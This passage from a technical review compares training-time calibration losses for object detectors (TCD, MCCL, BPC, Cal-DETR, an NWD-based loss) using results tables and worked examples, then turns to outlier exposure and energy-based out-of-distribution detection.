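Munir and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time and found that both parts were usually useful. On Cityscapes, D-ECE was 15.1% without TCD, 13.3% with the classification gap alone, 14.6% with the localisation gap alone and 9.4% with both. On KITTI, however, the localisation gap alone gave 11.2%, better than the 12.6% of the full loss.

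### MCCL: certainty from repeated dropout passes

Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023), in *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, proposed a loss called MCCL that also uses the network's uncertainty. They placed dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's features, just before the layers that output classes and boxes. They then ran several passes, with different features switched off each time, and measured uncertainty by how much the outputs varied.

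At each positive location, MCCL works as follows:

1. It averages the class logits over the passes and turns the result into an average confidence s̄ for each class.
2. It takes the variance of each class logit over the passes and computes a certainty c = 1 − tanh(variance). The function tanh squeezes the variance into the range from 0 to 1. A variance of 0 gives a certainty of 1, and a variance of 0.5 gives 0.54.
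3. It averages confidence and certainty, v = (s̄ + c)/2. For each class, it then compares the mean of v over the mini-batch with the share of positive locations that carry the class label, as MDCA does with confidence.
4. It computes a certainty g for the box in a similar way, and averages the absolute difference between g and the IoU of the mean box.

The auxiliary loss is the class gap plus β times the box gap. The detector's ordinary loss receives the averaged logits and boxes.

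The class gap penalizes a detector for correct, consistent predictions that a class is absent, because the formula counts certainty about a class as evidence that the class is present. Suppose there is no bus, and every pass gives the same very low "bus" logit at every location. Average confidence is close to 0 and certainty is 1, so v is about 0.5. The share of buses is 0, so the gap is also about 0.5. To close it, the network would have to make its "bus" logits vary more between passes.

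The box certainty has a related problem. Its uncertainty is

u = (1/J) Σⱼ [σⱼ² + (μⱼ − μ̄)²]

where μⱼ and σⱼ² are the mean and variance of each of the J numbers that describe the box, and μ̄ is the mean of the μⱼ. The squared difference measures how much those numbers differ from each other, which has nothing to do with disagreement between passes. If every pass gives 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, all variances are 0 but u is 0.085, and the certainty g = 1 − tanh(u) is 0.92 instead of 1.

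Despite these problems, the ablations by Pathiraja and colleagues suggest that MCCL has a useful effect during training. For FCOS trained on rendered street scenes and tested on real ones, D-ECE was 9.5% without MCCL. Averaging over dropout passes without either gap lowered it to 8.9%. The class gap alone gave 8.6%, the box gap alone 9.1%, and the full loss 6.6%.

### Results at home and under domain shift

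Both groups tested FCOS on several of the same datasets. Sim10K contains 10,000 street scenes from a video game, with labelled cars. KITTI and Cityscapes contain real street scenes, Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog to the Cityscapes images, and BDD100K contains frames from driving videos. Corrupted COCO contains COCO images with random distortions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without and then with the auxiliary loss, in per cent. AP is measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

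| Training and test data | D-ECE, TCD | AP, TCD | D-ECE, MCCL | AP, MCCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10K | 16.1 → 14.9 | 79.2 → 83.4 | 12.9 → 11.2 | 87.5 → 86.5 |
| KITTI | 15.1 → 12.6 | 94.1 → 94.7 | 9.5 → 7.8 | 94.5 → 93.8 |
| Cityscapes | 15.1 → 9.4 | 44.9 → 48.3 | 9.4 → 7.6 | 70.5 → 70.2 |
| COCO | 24.0 → 23.3 | 50.5 → 50.8 | 15.4 → 14.9 | 54.9 → 54.9 |
| Sim10K, tested on Cityscapes | 12.2 → 9.6 | 37.6 → 42.4 | 9.5 → 6.6 | 45.2 → 44.3 |
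| KITTI, tested on Cityscapes | 13.0 → 8.9 | 37.4 → 40.3 | 7.5 → 6.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |
| Cityscapes, tested on Foggy Cityscapes | 18.4 → 5.5 | 20.4 → 22.4 | 11.2 → 9.0 | 19.8 → 19.5 |
| Cityscapes, tested on BDD100K | 19.5 → 12.4 | 19.5 → 22.0 | 18.8 → 16.1 | 14.2 → 14.2 |
| COCO, tested on corrupted COCO | 23.3 → 22.4 | 27.9 → 28.1 | 15.9 → 14.5 | 30.0 → 30.0 |

The D-ECE columns for the two losses are not comparable, because Pathiraja and colleagues binned boxes by position and size as well as by confidence. D-ECE fell in every row for both losses. The improvements on COCO, the most varied of these datasets, were under one percentage point. MCCL's largest gain was on PASCAL VOC, where D-ECE fell from 11.9% to 6.0% and AP from 59.7% to 59.2%. When that detector was tested on clip art, watercolours and comics, D-ECE started between 1.5% and 3.8% and fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

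TCD also appears to improve AP, by more than four points to 83.4% on Sim10K, but part of this gain could reflect a weak baseline. The FCOS detector that Pathiraja and colleagues trained on Sim10K without a calibration loss reached 87.5%, though the training settings may have differed.

Results on other detectors were mixed. For Faster R-CNN, TCD lowered D-ECE from 23.7% to 14.5% on Sim10K and from 16.2% to 11.0% on Cityscapes, compared with 15.0% and 13.6% for temperature scaling. TCD also raised AP slightly on both datasets. For Deformable DETR, Munir and colleagues reduced D-ECE from 14.9% to 6.1% on Sim10K, but only from 16.1% to 15.7% on Cityscapes, where AP fell from 48.3% to 46.0%. MCCL reduced Deformable DETR's D-ECE from 6.3% to 3.9% on KITTI, but by only 0.03 points on COCO.

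Munir and colleagues reported no error bars. In a later study with three splits of the training data, Popordanoska and colleagues reported a D-ECE of 13.2% ± 1.2 for plain FCOS on Cityscapes. Several of the smaller gains could therefore be due to chance.

Munir and colleagues also used TCD in domain adaptation, where a detector trains on labelled images from one domain and unlabelled images from another. Many adaptation methods use the detector's own confident boxes on the unlabelled images as labels, called pseudo-labels. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, explains that miscalibration is harmful here because overconfident false boxes become labels and correct boxes with low confidence are discarded. According to the survey, calibration can get worse even when the method makes the features of the two domains alike.

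Adding TCD to one such method, SSAL, lowered D-ECE on Cityscapes from 13.6% to 8.5% after adaptation from Sim10K, and raised AP from 49.5% to 51.4%. Munir and colleagues then also softened the pseudo-labels, multiplying each by one minus an uncertainty computed from dropout passes. This reduced D-ECE to 7.9%, but AP fell to 50.7%. For the two-stage method SWDA, TCD reduced D-ECE from 14.6% to 13.8% but also lowered AP from 40.9% to 40.0%. With SSAL, TCD's target on the unlabelled images is only as accurate as the pseudo-labels, so if a pseudo-label marks a shadow as a car, TCD will help make the detector confident that the shadow is a car.

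### How errors cancel

DCA can be 0 even when a detector gives its wrong boxes higher confidence than its correct ones. For example, a detector might output four "car" boxes with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, of which only the last two are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so DCA is 0. MDCA's gap for "car" is also 0 if half of the boxes contain cars. D-ECE, however, is 0.9, because precision is 0 in the bin around 0.9 and 1 in the bin around 0.1.

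The gradient doesn't distinguish correct boxes from wrong ones either. If the last confidence in the example were 0.2, the average would be 0.525, slightly above the accuracy of 0.5, and DCA would push all four confidences down equally. This would improve the confidences of the two wrong boxes and worsen those of the two correct ones.

DCA and MDCA can at best correct the overall level of the confidences, so the ordinary loss has to correct the confidence of each box. The log loss is 2.3 for each of the four boxes and would drop to 0.1 if the confidences were swapped, so its gradient moves each confidence in the right direction.

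TCD would be nonzero here. If the two correct boxes have an IoU of 0.8, their confidences are 0.7 too low, and the localisation gap pushes them up. The two wrong boxes aren't counted in that gap if they lie on background.

Popordanoska and colleagues state the weakness as a general result: the classification gap is only a lower bound on calibration error. Let S be the confidence and let Y be 1 if the object is a car and 0 if it isn't. Calibration error averages the absolute gaps at the different levels of confidence, whereas the classification gap averages first and takes the absolute value afterwards. Gaps of opposite sign can then cancel, so

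| E[Y] − E[S] | ≤ E[ | E[Y | S] − S | ]

A large classification gap proves that a detector is miscalibrated, but a gap of zero doesn't prove that it is calibrated. Popordanoska and colleagues write the absolute value inside the average, as E[|S − Y|], which would reverse the inequality, but the result holds for the formula that TCD uses.

The localisation gap is an upper bound instead:

E[ | E[IoU | S] − S | ] ≤ E[ | IoU − S | ]

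If this gap is zero, confidence matches expected overlap for the boxes it covers. But like LaACE0, which has the same form, it can be large for a calibrated detector. Two boxes with a confidence of 0.7 and IoUs of 0.9 and 0.5 are calibrated, yet the localisation gap is 0.2. TCD averages a lower bound on one calibration error with an upper bound on another, so its value doesn't measure how well calibrated the detector is. MCCL's two gaps have the same form, with certainty partly or wholly replacing confidence.

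### A density estimator as a training loss

Popordanoska and colleagues replaced these gaps with the kernel density estimator described earlier, which compares each box's confidence with the correctness of boxes of similar confidence. In the four-box example with a narrow kernel, the only box close to each box at 0.9 is the other one at 0.9, which is also wrong, so their local precision is 0. The boxes at 0.1 have a local precision of 1. Every gap is 0.9, so the estimate is also 0.9. Using this estimate as a loss pushes the two high confidences down and the two low ones up.

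The estimate varies smoothly with the confidences, and a developer can add it to the ordinary loss with a weight λ. For training, Popordanoska and colleagues defined correctness as the IoU itself, so the loss pulls confidence towards expected overlap. They trained RetinaNet and FCOS on Cityscapes with the extra loss. They also took three detectors already trained on COCO and fine-tuned them for three passes through the training images. In the table, calibration error is their own estimate, in per cent, and AP is averaged over several IoU thresholds.

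| Detector and data | Calibration error | AP |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, trained on Cityscapes | 23.3 → 17.3 | 34.6 → 32.6 |
| FCOS, trained on Cityscapes | 14.4 → 13.1 | 34.8 → 33.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned on COCO | 31.8 → 26.9 | 36.1 → 34.7 |
| RetinaNet, fine-tuned on COCO | 21.9 → 9.7 | 30.8 → 30.1 |
| FCOS, fine-tuned on COCO | 24.4 → 15.3 | 34.0 → 33.4 |

Calibration improved in all five cases, and AP fell by 0.6 to 2.0 points. The improvements on COCO were much larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.4 points. On Cityscapes, RetinaNet's calibration error was 17.3% ± 3.2, and temperature scaling reached 18.7% ± 2.1 without loss of AP. In the same comparison, TCD raised the calibration error of both detectors.

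Calibration can also improve against one target while worsening against another. For FCOS on Cityscapes, the error against expected overlap fell while D-ECE rose from 13.2% to 17.5%. A user who needs the probability that a box is correct would have to train with a definition of correctness that includes the IoU threshold.

Fine-tuning makes the method practical for someone who has the weights and training images but can't do a full training run. For Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, one epoch reduced calibration error from 28.5% to 25.9%, while AP fell from 35.4% to 34.4%. After five epochs, the error was 26.2% and AP had risen to 35.8%. These figures compare the fine-tuned detector with the original, not with one fine-tuned for as long without the extra loss, so additional training may account for some of the changes.

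### What the dropout passes and small batches cost

Dropout passes slow down training, even though only the last layers have to run repeatedly. Pathiraja and colleagues measured 0.143 seconds per iteration with one pass and 0.350 seconds with ten. On COCO, the extra passes lowered D-ECE only slightly, from 16.6% for the baseline to 16.3% with three passes and 16.2% with ten.

*Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) avoids the repeated passes in detectors of the DETR family, which refine their predictions through a series of decoder layers that each produce class logits. It computes the variance of the logits across those layers and still converts it to certainty with 1 − tanh, but multiplies the final logits by the certainty instead of comparing certainty with class frequency.

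The density estimator compares every box with every other, so 5,000 boxes require about 25 million comparisons. One-stage detectors produce far more than 5,000 candidates during training. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore used a random subset for RetinaNet and FCOS, after finding on synthetic data that a few thousand points give a good estimate.

Small batches add noise to losses that compare averages. Suppose a calibrated detector outputs ten boxes with a confidence of 0.8. The number of correct boxes varies by chance, so DCA averages about 0.10 even though there is nothing to correct. With 100 boxes, it averages about 0.03. A detector's mini-batch contains thousands of locations, but the effective number of examples is much smaller because the locations come from a few images and neighbouring ones tend to be right or wrong together.

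Very small batches also bias the result. When a batch has a single box, DCA is the absolute difference between the box's confidence and 1 if the box is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. If such boxes are correct 80% of the time, DCA pushes the confidence up in 80% of batches and down in 20%, with equal force, so it drives the confidence towards 1 instead of 0.8. Larger batches remove this bias but make errors more likely to cancel out. On CIFAR-10, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found the best calibration with 64 or 128 images per batch, and slightly worse calibration with smaller or larger batches. They attribute the decline for large batches to poorer generalisation, which they also saw with focal loss alone.

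Rare classes are the most affected, because many batches contain few or no examples of them. Munir and colleagues say that TCD may help less for classes with few instances, but Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that MDCA benefits rare classes because it measures the gap for each class separately. They tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes. Adding MDCA to focal loss reduced class-wise calibration error at every degree of imbalance, though label smoothing and an older calibration loss called MMCE both did better when the imbalance was most extreme.

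## Losses that adjust the confidence of each box

DCA and MDCA compare averages over a mini-batch, so they push the confidences of correct and wrong boxes in the same direction. Other training-time methods act on each prediction separately. The oldest come from image classification and lower every high confidence, whether or not the prediction is correct. BPC, a loss for detectors, depends on whether each box is correct.

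### Restraint without regard to correctness

DCA penalises a network that lowers its log loss merely by becoming more confident. Several other methods weaken the incentive to do so.

An entropy penalty subtracts a multiple of the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, from the loss, which encourages the network to spread its probabilities over the classes. With two classes, H is 0.69 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.33 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

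Label smoothing changes the training target. With K classes and a smoothing strength ε, the target is 1 − ε + ε/K for the labelled class and ε/K for each of the others. If a fraction q of similar examples show a car, the smoothed loss is lowest at

p = (1 − ε)q + ε/K.

With two classes and ε = 0.1, the label-smoothing loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.95 for examples that are always cars, which is underconfident. Label smoothing therefore improves calibration only if the network would otherwise be overconfident.

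Focal loss reduces the reward for additional confidence. When the probability of the correct label rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the log loss falls by 0.095, but focal loss with the factor (1 − p)² falls by only 0.001.

Munir and colleagues, in the paper on Cal-DETR, note that such constraints can lead to uninformative solutions. Margin-based label smoothing (MbLS) is an attempt to avoid this. It leaves differences between logits alone until they exceed a margin m, and adds the penalty

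Σₖ max(0, maxⱼ zⱼ − zₖ − m)

where the z are the logits. With a margin of 10, logits of 8, 1 and 0 incur no penalty. Logits of 12, 1 and 0 exceed the margin by 1 and 2, so the penalty is 3.

MbLS can make a detector's calibration much worse. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) added MbLS to Deformable DETR in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, the paper that introduced BPC. On COCO, D-ECE rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, even though AP improved from 44.0 to 44.4. D-ECE also rose from 10.3% to 22.5% on Sim10K and, according to the paper's supplement, from 11.8% to 20.9% on PASCAL VOC. On Cityscapes, however, it fell from 13.8% to 12.1%.

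A likely reason for the harm is that Deformable DETR already trains with focal loss. If a detector's boxes at 0.6 confidence are correct 80% of the time, any method that lowers their confidence will increase the calibration error. A method that doesn't use the correctness of the boxes has no signal that their confidence should be raised instead.

MbLS also fits this detector poorly because Deformable DETR applies a separate sigmoid to each logit. The difference between logits determines the confidence under a softmax, but not under separate sigmoids. For example, MbLS treats logits of 2 and −3 the same as logits of −1 and −6 because the difference is 5 in each pair, but the higher logit gives a confidence of 0.88 in the first pair and 0.27 in the second.

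### BPC: four groups of boxes

BPC stands for "bridging precision and confidence". It adapts an idea from *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020), which trained classifiers to be certain when they are accurate and uncertain when they are likely to be wrong.

Munir and colleagues sort the boxes in a mini-batch into four groups. A box is accurate if it has the right class and a sufficient IoU with a true object, and confident if its confidence s is at least 0.5. The share of boxes in the two desirable groups is

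(accurate and confident + inaccurate and not confident) / all boxes.

Training should raise this share, but a small change in confidence usually doesn't move any box to a different group, so the share gives the network no gradient. BPC replaces each box's count of 1 with a number that varies smoothly with s. The table shows this for four boxes. The boxes with confidence 0.9 and 0.4 are correct, and those with confidence 0.7 and 0.2 are wrong.

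| Group | Smooth count of a box | Box in the example | Its count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC: accurate, confident | s × tanh(s) | correct at 0.9 | 0.645 |
| AN: accurate, not confident | s × (1 − tanh(s)) | correct at 0.4 | 0.248 |
| IC: inaccurate, confident | (1 − s) × tanh(s) | wrong at 0.7 | 0.181 |
| IN: inaccurate, not confident | (1 − s) × (1 − tanh(s)) | wrong at 0.2 | 0.642 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the desirable share, computed from the sums of these counts. It simplifies to

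L = log(1 + (AN + IC) / (AC + IN)).

In the example, AN + IC is 0.429 and AC + IN is 1.287, so the loss is about 0.29. BPC adds this to the detector's ordinary loss with no extra weight. Missed objects don't enter the formula, because they have no confidence to adjust.

### What the BPC formula rewards

Under the formula, lowering the confidence of the wrong box from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the loss from 0.29 to 0.31, when it should reduce it. The loss rises because the box's count, (1 − s) × tanh(s), rises from 0.181 to 0.215. Above a confidence of about 0.47, the count falls as confidence increases, reaching 0 at a confidence of 1. The gradient therefore pushes a wrong, confident box towards even higher confidence.

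The correct box at 0.4 has the same problem in reverse. Raising its confidence to 0.45 increases its count from 0.248 to 0.260 and slightly increases the loss, so the gradient pushes its confidence down.

The formula pushes boxes above 0.5 up and boxes below 0.5 down, whether they are correct or not, so only the two boxes already on the desirable side of the threshold get a gradient in the right direction. If the wrong box at 0.7 dropped to just under 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.15. But the loss rises as the confidence drops from 0.7 toward 0.5, then falls suddenly at 0.5, and the gradient doesn't reflect that sudden fall.

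Even without this problem, calibrated confidences would not minimise the BPC loss. Suppose five boxes each have a confidence of 0.8 and four of them are correct. Their D-ECE is 0, but their BPC loss is 0.06. Raising all five confidences to 1 lowers the BPC loss to 0 but raises D-ECE to 0.20. The intended optimum is a confidence of 1 for every correct box and 0 for every wrong one, which requires the detector to distinguish the two perfectly.

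The published conference version has the same formula as the preprint, so a misprint in only one of them can't explain these results. The released code could still compute the counts differently, so the calculations show a fault in the printed formula but don't show that training pushed the actual detectors in the wrong direction.

The trained detectors behaved more as BPC was intended to make them behave than as its printed formula implies. Munir and colleagues report that BPC increased the combined number of accurate, confident boxes and inaccurate, unconfident ones, and decreased the combined number in the other two groups. A loss that only pushed confidences away from 0.5 would not by itself move boxes across the threshold. The detector's ordinary loss may have moved them, or the code may differ from the formula. Spreading out the confidences may also help a detector that focal loss has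 made too cautious. Comparing the printed formula with a version in which all four gradients point the right way could separate these explanations.

### Results with BPC

BPC lowered Deformable DETR's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8% to 10.3%, while AP fell from 44.0 to 43.7. On Cityscapes, it lowered D-ECE from 13.8% to 9.9%, and AP stayed at 26.8. MDCA, the loss on class averages, lowered D-ECE only to 12.2% on COCO and 13.4% on Cityscapes.

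BPC also reduced calibration error under domain shift in most tests. In simulated fog, the Cityscapes detector had a D-ECE of 12.5% with BPC and 19.5% without it, and its AP was slightly higher with BPC. On corrupted COCO, BPC lowered D-ECE from 10.8% to 9.4% but also lowered AP by 0.7 points.

Munir and colleagues report uneven gains in their supplement. On PASCAL VOC, D-ECE fell only from 11.8% to 11.2%. When they tested that detector on artwork, D-ECE fell from 14.4% to 12.1% for comics and from 11.1% to 9.3% for watercolours, but only from 11.0% to 10.8% for clip art. For the one-stage detector FCOS, BPC lowered D-ECE on COCO only from 22.0% to 20.9%.

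Munir and colleagues tuned BPC on a part of Sim10K. Three random seeds gave D-ECE values between 8.6% and 9.1%, so differences of half a point are within the noise. The threshold mattered more, with D-ECE at 9.7% for a threshold of 0.4, 9.1% for 0.5 and 11.2% for 0.6. AP fell from 50.3 with one image per batch to 47.3 with four, while D-ECE varied between 8.9% and 10.5% without a clear trend. They chose two images per batch as a compromise.

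### Cal-DETR: scaling logits by disagreement

Cal-DETR leaves the confidence threshold out and uses disagreement between the decoder layers instead. If u is the variance of a class logit across the layers, the final logit z becomes

z′ = z × (1 − tanh(u))

The classification loss then uses z′. A "car" logit of 2 with a variance of 0.5 becomes 1.08, which lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.75. This adds almost no computation, because the detector already computes the logits of all layers.

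Scaling a logit moves it towards 0, which corresponds to a sigmoid confidence of 0.5. If the final logit is −2 instead, the same variance raises the confidence from 0.12 to 0.25. Disagreement therefore makes the detector less sure about a car's absence as well as its presence. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but most slots contain no object, and for them the scaling makes a false "car" detection more likely. Training can compensate because the loss is computed from the scaled logits and penalises these raised confidences.

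Variance across layers also reflects more than uncertainty, because the decoder is supposed to refine its predictions from layer to layer. If a "car" logit rises steadily from 0 to 3 over six layers, its variance is 1.05, and the scaling cuts the final confidence from 0.95 to 0.66, even though the layers moved consistently towards the same answer. To give confident predictions, the network has to settle on them in its early layers.

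### Cal-DETR: mixing logits

The other part of Cal-DETR is an additional loss on mixed logits. It uses only the positive slots, which are those that training has paired with true objects. Munir and colleagues average the logits of all positive slots and mix a little of this average into each slot:

mixed logits = α × own logits + (1 − α) × average logits

with α = 0.9. They mix the labels in a similar way. Suppose an image holds a car, a person and a dog, and the "car" logits of their three slots are 4, −3 and −4. The average is −1, so the mixed "car" logit of the car's slot is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 3.5. The target for this slot is 0.90 for "car" and 0.05 each for "person" and "dog". The classification loss on the mixed logits, multiplied by 0.5, is added to the ordinary one.

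This is close to label smoothing, except that the 0.10 taken from the labelled class goes only to classes present in the image. It limits the confidence of every positive slot, whether or not its box is correct. If all objects in an image are cars, the shares add up to a "car" target of 1, so there is no smoothing. This is always the case on Sim10K, where "car" is the only class.

Most of Cal-DETR's calibration gain on COCO came from mixing, a form of label smoothing, rather than from logit scaling, which uses the uncertainty estimate presented as guiding the method. D-ECE was 12.8% (AP 44.0) for plain Deformable DETR, 11.0% (44.1) with logit scaling alone, 9.5% (43.5) with mixing alone and 8.4% (44.4) with both. Adding scaling to mixing therefore lowered D-ECE by about one point and recovered the AP lost with mixing alone.

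Calibration depends on the amount and form of mixing. On images held out from the Cityscapes training set, D-ECE was about 8% for α = 0.9 or 0.8, but about 10% for 0.7 or 0.6. Drawing α at random, as the older mixup technique for classifiers does, gave a D-ECE of 11.7% on the Cityscapes test images, compared with 8.4% for a fixed α.

The papers on BPC and Cal-DETR report identical results for plain Deformable DETR and for MbLS, so their D-ECE figures, in per cent, can stand side by side:

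| Training and test data | No extra method | MbLS | BPC | Cal-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.8 | 15.7 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| COCO, tested on corrupted COCO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Cityscapes | 13.8 | 12.1 | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Cityscapes, tested on Foggy Cityscapes | 19.5 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Cityscapes, tested on BDD100K | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| Sim10K | 10.3 | 22.5 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Sim10K, tested on BDD100K | 7.3 | 16.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

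Cal-DETR clearly beats BPC only on COCO and Cityscapes themselves. The two are level on Sim10K. Cal-DETR has the better record on accuracy. Its AP stayed the same or rose in all seven tests, and the largest gain was 1.6 points, on Cityscapes.

Munir and colleagues also applied Cal-DETR to two other detectors of the DETR family. On COCO, D-ECE fell from 15.5% to 11.7% for DINO, a more accurate detector, with AP unchanged at 49.0. For UP-DETR, it fell only from 25.5% to 23.9%, which left the detector badly miscalibrated. Munir and colleagues expect Cal-DETR to work less well when some classes are much rarer than others.

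These results don't show that either method is better than correcting the confidence after training. Kuzucu and colleagues later reported that one such correction, isotonic regression, applied to an ordinary Deformable DETR, beat Cal-DETR by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO.

### Changing what counts as a good box

The methods so far use IoU to measure how well a box fits. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, argue that IoU is the wrong measure for tiny objects, and that a calibration loss built on it suppresses confidences that should be high. They studied HIT-UAV, a collection of infrared drone images taken from heights of 60 to 130 metres, in which the median person occupies 12 by 19 pixels.

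If a predicted box has the right size but lies d pixels too far to one side, its IoU is

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

where w is the width of the box. An error of two pixels gives an IoU of 0.88 for a box 32 pixels wide and 0.33 for a box four pixels wide. Once d reaches w, the IoU is 0, and a near miss looks the same as a box on the other side of the image.

Zhang and Su replace IoU with the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD), which despite its name is a similarity between 0 and 1. It treats each box as a two-dimensional bell curve, centred on the box and as wide and high as the box requires. The distance D between two such curves is given by

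D² = dₓ² + dᵧ² + ((w − w′)/2)² + ((h − h′)/2)²

where dₓ and dᵧ are the offsets between the centres, and w, h, w′ and h′ are the widths and heights of the two boxes. The similarity is

NWD = exp(−D / C).

The constant C is the typical size of a person's box in the training images, 15.6 pixels for HIT-UAV. A sideways error of two pixels now gives 0.88 for a box of any width.

Among boxes with an IoU below 0.5 and no other person they could belong to, 83.8% had an NWD above 0.5. Their median centre offset was 4.5 pixels, which supports the claim that many of them lie on the person. But an NWD of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because a box of the right size can reach it with an offset of up to 10.8 pixels. A box ten pixels to the side of a person four pixels wide doesn't touch that person. Such a box may still be useful to a rescue team that needs to know roughly where someone is, but cropping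 the box for further analysis requires overlap.

The loss itself is simple:

L = (1/n) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − yᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the confidence of a prediction and yᵢ is its NWD with the matched person, or 0 if there is no match. Zhang and Su call this form of loss BPC, but it has none of the four groups that define the BPC of Munir and colleagues. It is closer to the localisation gap in TCD, so Zhang and Su's experiments don't test the original BPC.

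They trained YOLOv8-s, a small one-stage detector, in three ways: without a calibration loss, with a calibration loss whose target yᵢ is IoU, and with one whose target is NWD. The test images are grouped into low, medium and high contrast by how clearly people stand out from the background. For each group, the table gives the average gap between confidence and IoU, and between confidence and NWD, in per cent. Each figure is a mean over three training runs.

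| Training | Gap to IoU | Gap to NWD | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration loss | 6.89 / 6.49 / 6.53 | 8.77 / 8.95 / 9.14 | 93.5 |
| IoU as target | 7.61 / 7.33 / 6.82 | 9.57 / 9.93 / 9.48 | 93.5 |
| NWD as target | 7.11 / 7.15 / 6.71 | 8.61 / 9.14 / 8.68 | 93.6 |

NWD was a better target than IoU in all three groups and on both measures. But compared with no calibration loss, it widened the gap to IoU in every group, and it narrowed the gap to NWD by less than the variation between training runs without the loss. Zhang and Su reply that the gap to IoU has the same fault they are trying to correct. They therefore added a measure that uses neither IoU nor NWD, counting a box as correct if its centre is within three pixels of the person's centre. On that measure, the squared error of the confidences was 0.0419 without a calibration loss, 0.0455 with the IoU target and 0.0415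 with the NWD target. The NWD target therefore avoided the increase in error seen with the IoU target, but was little better than using no calibration loss.

Two of the ablations fit the geometric argument less well than Zhang and Su suggest. One used NWD only for people less than six pixels wide, which should capture much of the benefit if the failure of IoU on very small boxes were the whole problem. Its gaps to NWD were 9.37%, 10.00% and 9.91%, barely better than the IoU target in one group and worse in the other two. Zhang and Su attribute this to conflicting gradients from two kinds of target in the same batch.

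In the other ablation, they rescaled the NWD targets to have the same mean and variance as the IoU targets. The gain shrank in every group and disappeared at low contrast. Rescaling keeps the ordering of the boxes, so this result suggests that much of the gain came from the NWD targets being generally higher. They conclude instead that the ordering of the boxes under NWD produces the gain.

Corrections after training were competitive here too. Isotonic regression, fitted on validation images to the detector trained with the IoU target, reduced the gap to IoU to 6.71%, 6.35% and 6.11%. These gaps were smaller than those from the NWD loss in all groups, and the gaps to NWD were roughly the same. Applying isotonic regression to the NWD-trained detector reduced both of its gaps, to about 6.4%, 6.4% and 6.1% for IoU and 8.2%, 8.8% and 8.6% for NWD. The NWD loss has the advantage of producing a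 detector that needs no correction step, so there is no correction to refit for a new sensor or flying height.

Zhang and Su repeated the experiment on FLIR ADAS, a collection of infrared street scenes with larger objects. Compared with training without a calibration loss, the NWD target reduced the gap to NWD in low-contrast images from 8.86% to 7.53% and the gap to IoU from 7.05% to 6.37%. In the other two groups, neither gap changed by more than half a percentage point. Overall AP fell from 74.1 to 72.3.

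## Training detectors against outliers

The losses described so far use only examples of known classes, so they do not train a detector to lower its confidence when it labels a fox "dog". A more direct approach is to train on outliers, examples that belong to none of the known classes, and penalise the network for treating them as known. Researchers first tried this with image classifiers.

### Outlier exposure

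Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers on their usual training images together with a large collection of unrelated ones. Known images get the ordinary log loss. For each outlier, they add λ times

H = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. H is lowest when all K classes have the same probability. With three classes, logits of (5, 1, 0) give one class a probability of 0.98, and H is 3.02. Logits of (1, 1, 0) give 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and H is 1.20, close to the minimum of 1.10.

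For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on kinds of outliers absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, AUROC rose from 64.9% to 92.2%. It also rose from 88.8% to 97.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a separate sigmoid for each class, as in RetinaNet.

The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to known images and used the results as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Images generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN) raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further fine-tuning on real images raised it to 97.2%. Using 30 classes of outliers was clearly better than using ten, but using 50 was hardly better than using 30.

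The training outliers didn't have to resemble the unknown test images. A classifier of house numbers became better at rejecting emojis after training with natural photographs as outliers. But *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images are not very informative for finding manufacturing defects, and that the approach works less well when the known data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle.

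### The energy score

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on their overall level:

E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is low if at least one class logit is high. For logits of (5, 1, 0), the exponentials add up to 152.1 and the energy is −5.02. For (1, 1, 0), they add up to 6.4 and the energy is −1.86. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of (3, 0) and (10, 7), but their energies are −3.05 and −10.05.

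In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which was an unknown object for that classifier. The energies of the two images were −11.19 and −7.11. Using energy instead of confidence, without retraining, lowered the classifier's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six test collections.

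Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how probable an image is under the training data, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Adding 10 to every logit of an image lowers its energy by 10 but leaves the class probabilities and the log loss unchanged. In practice, training tends to lower the energy of known images by raising the logit of the correct class, but it doesn't directly constrain the energy of unknown images.

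Energy-regularised fine-tuning adds such a constraint. To the log loss it adds 0.1 times

L = mean over known images of max(0, E − m_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, m_out − E)²

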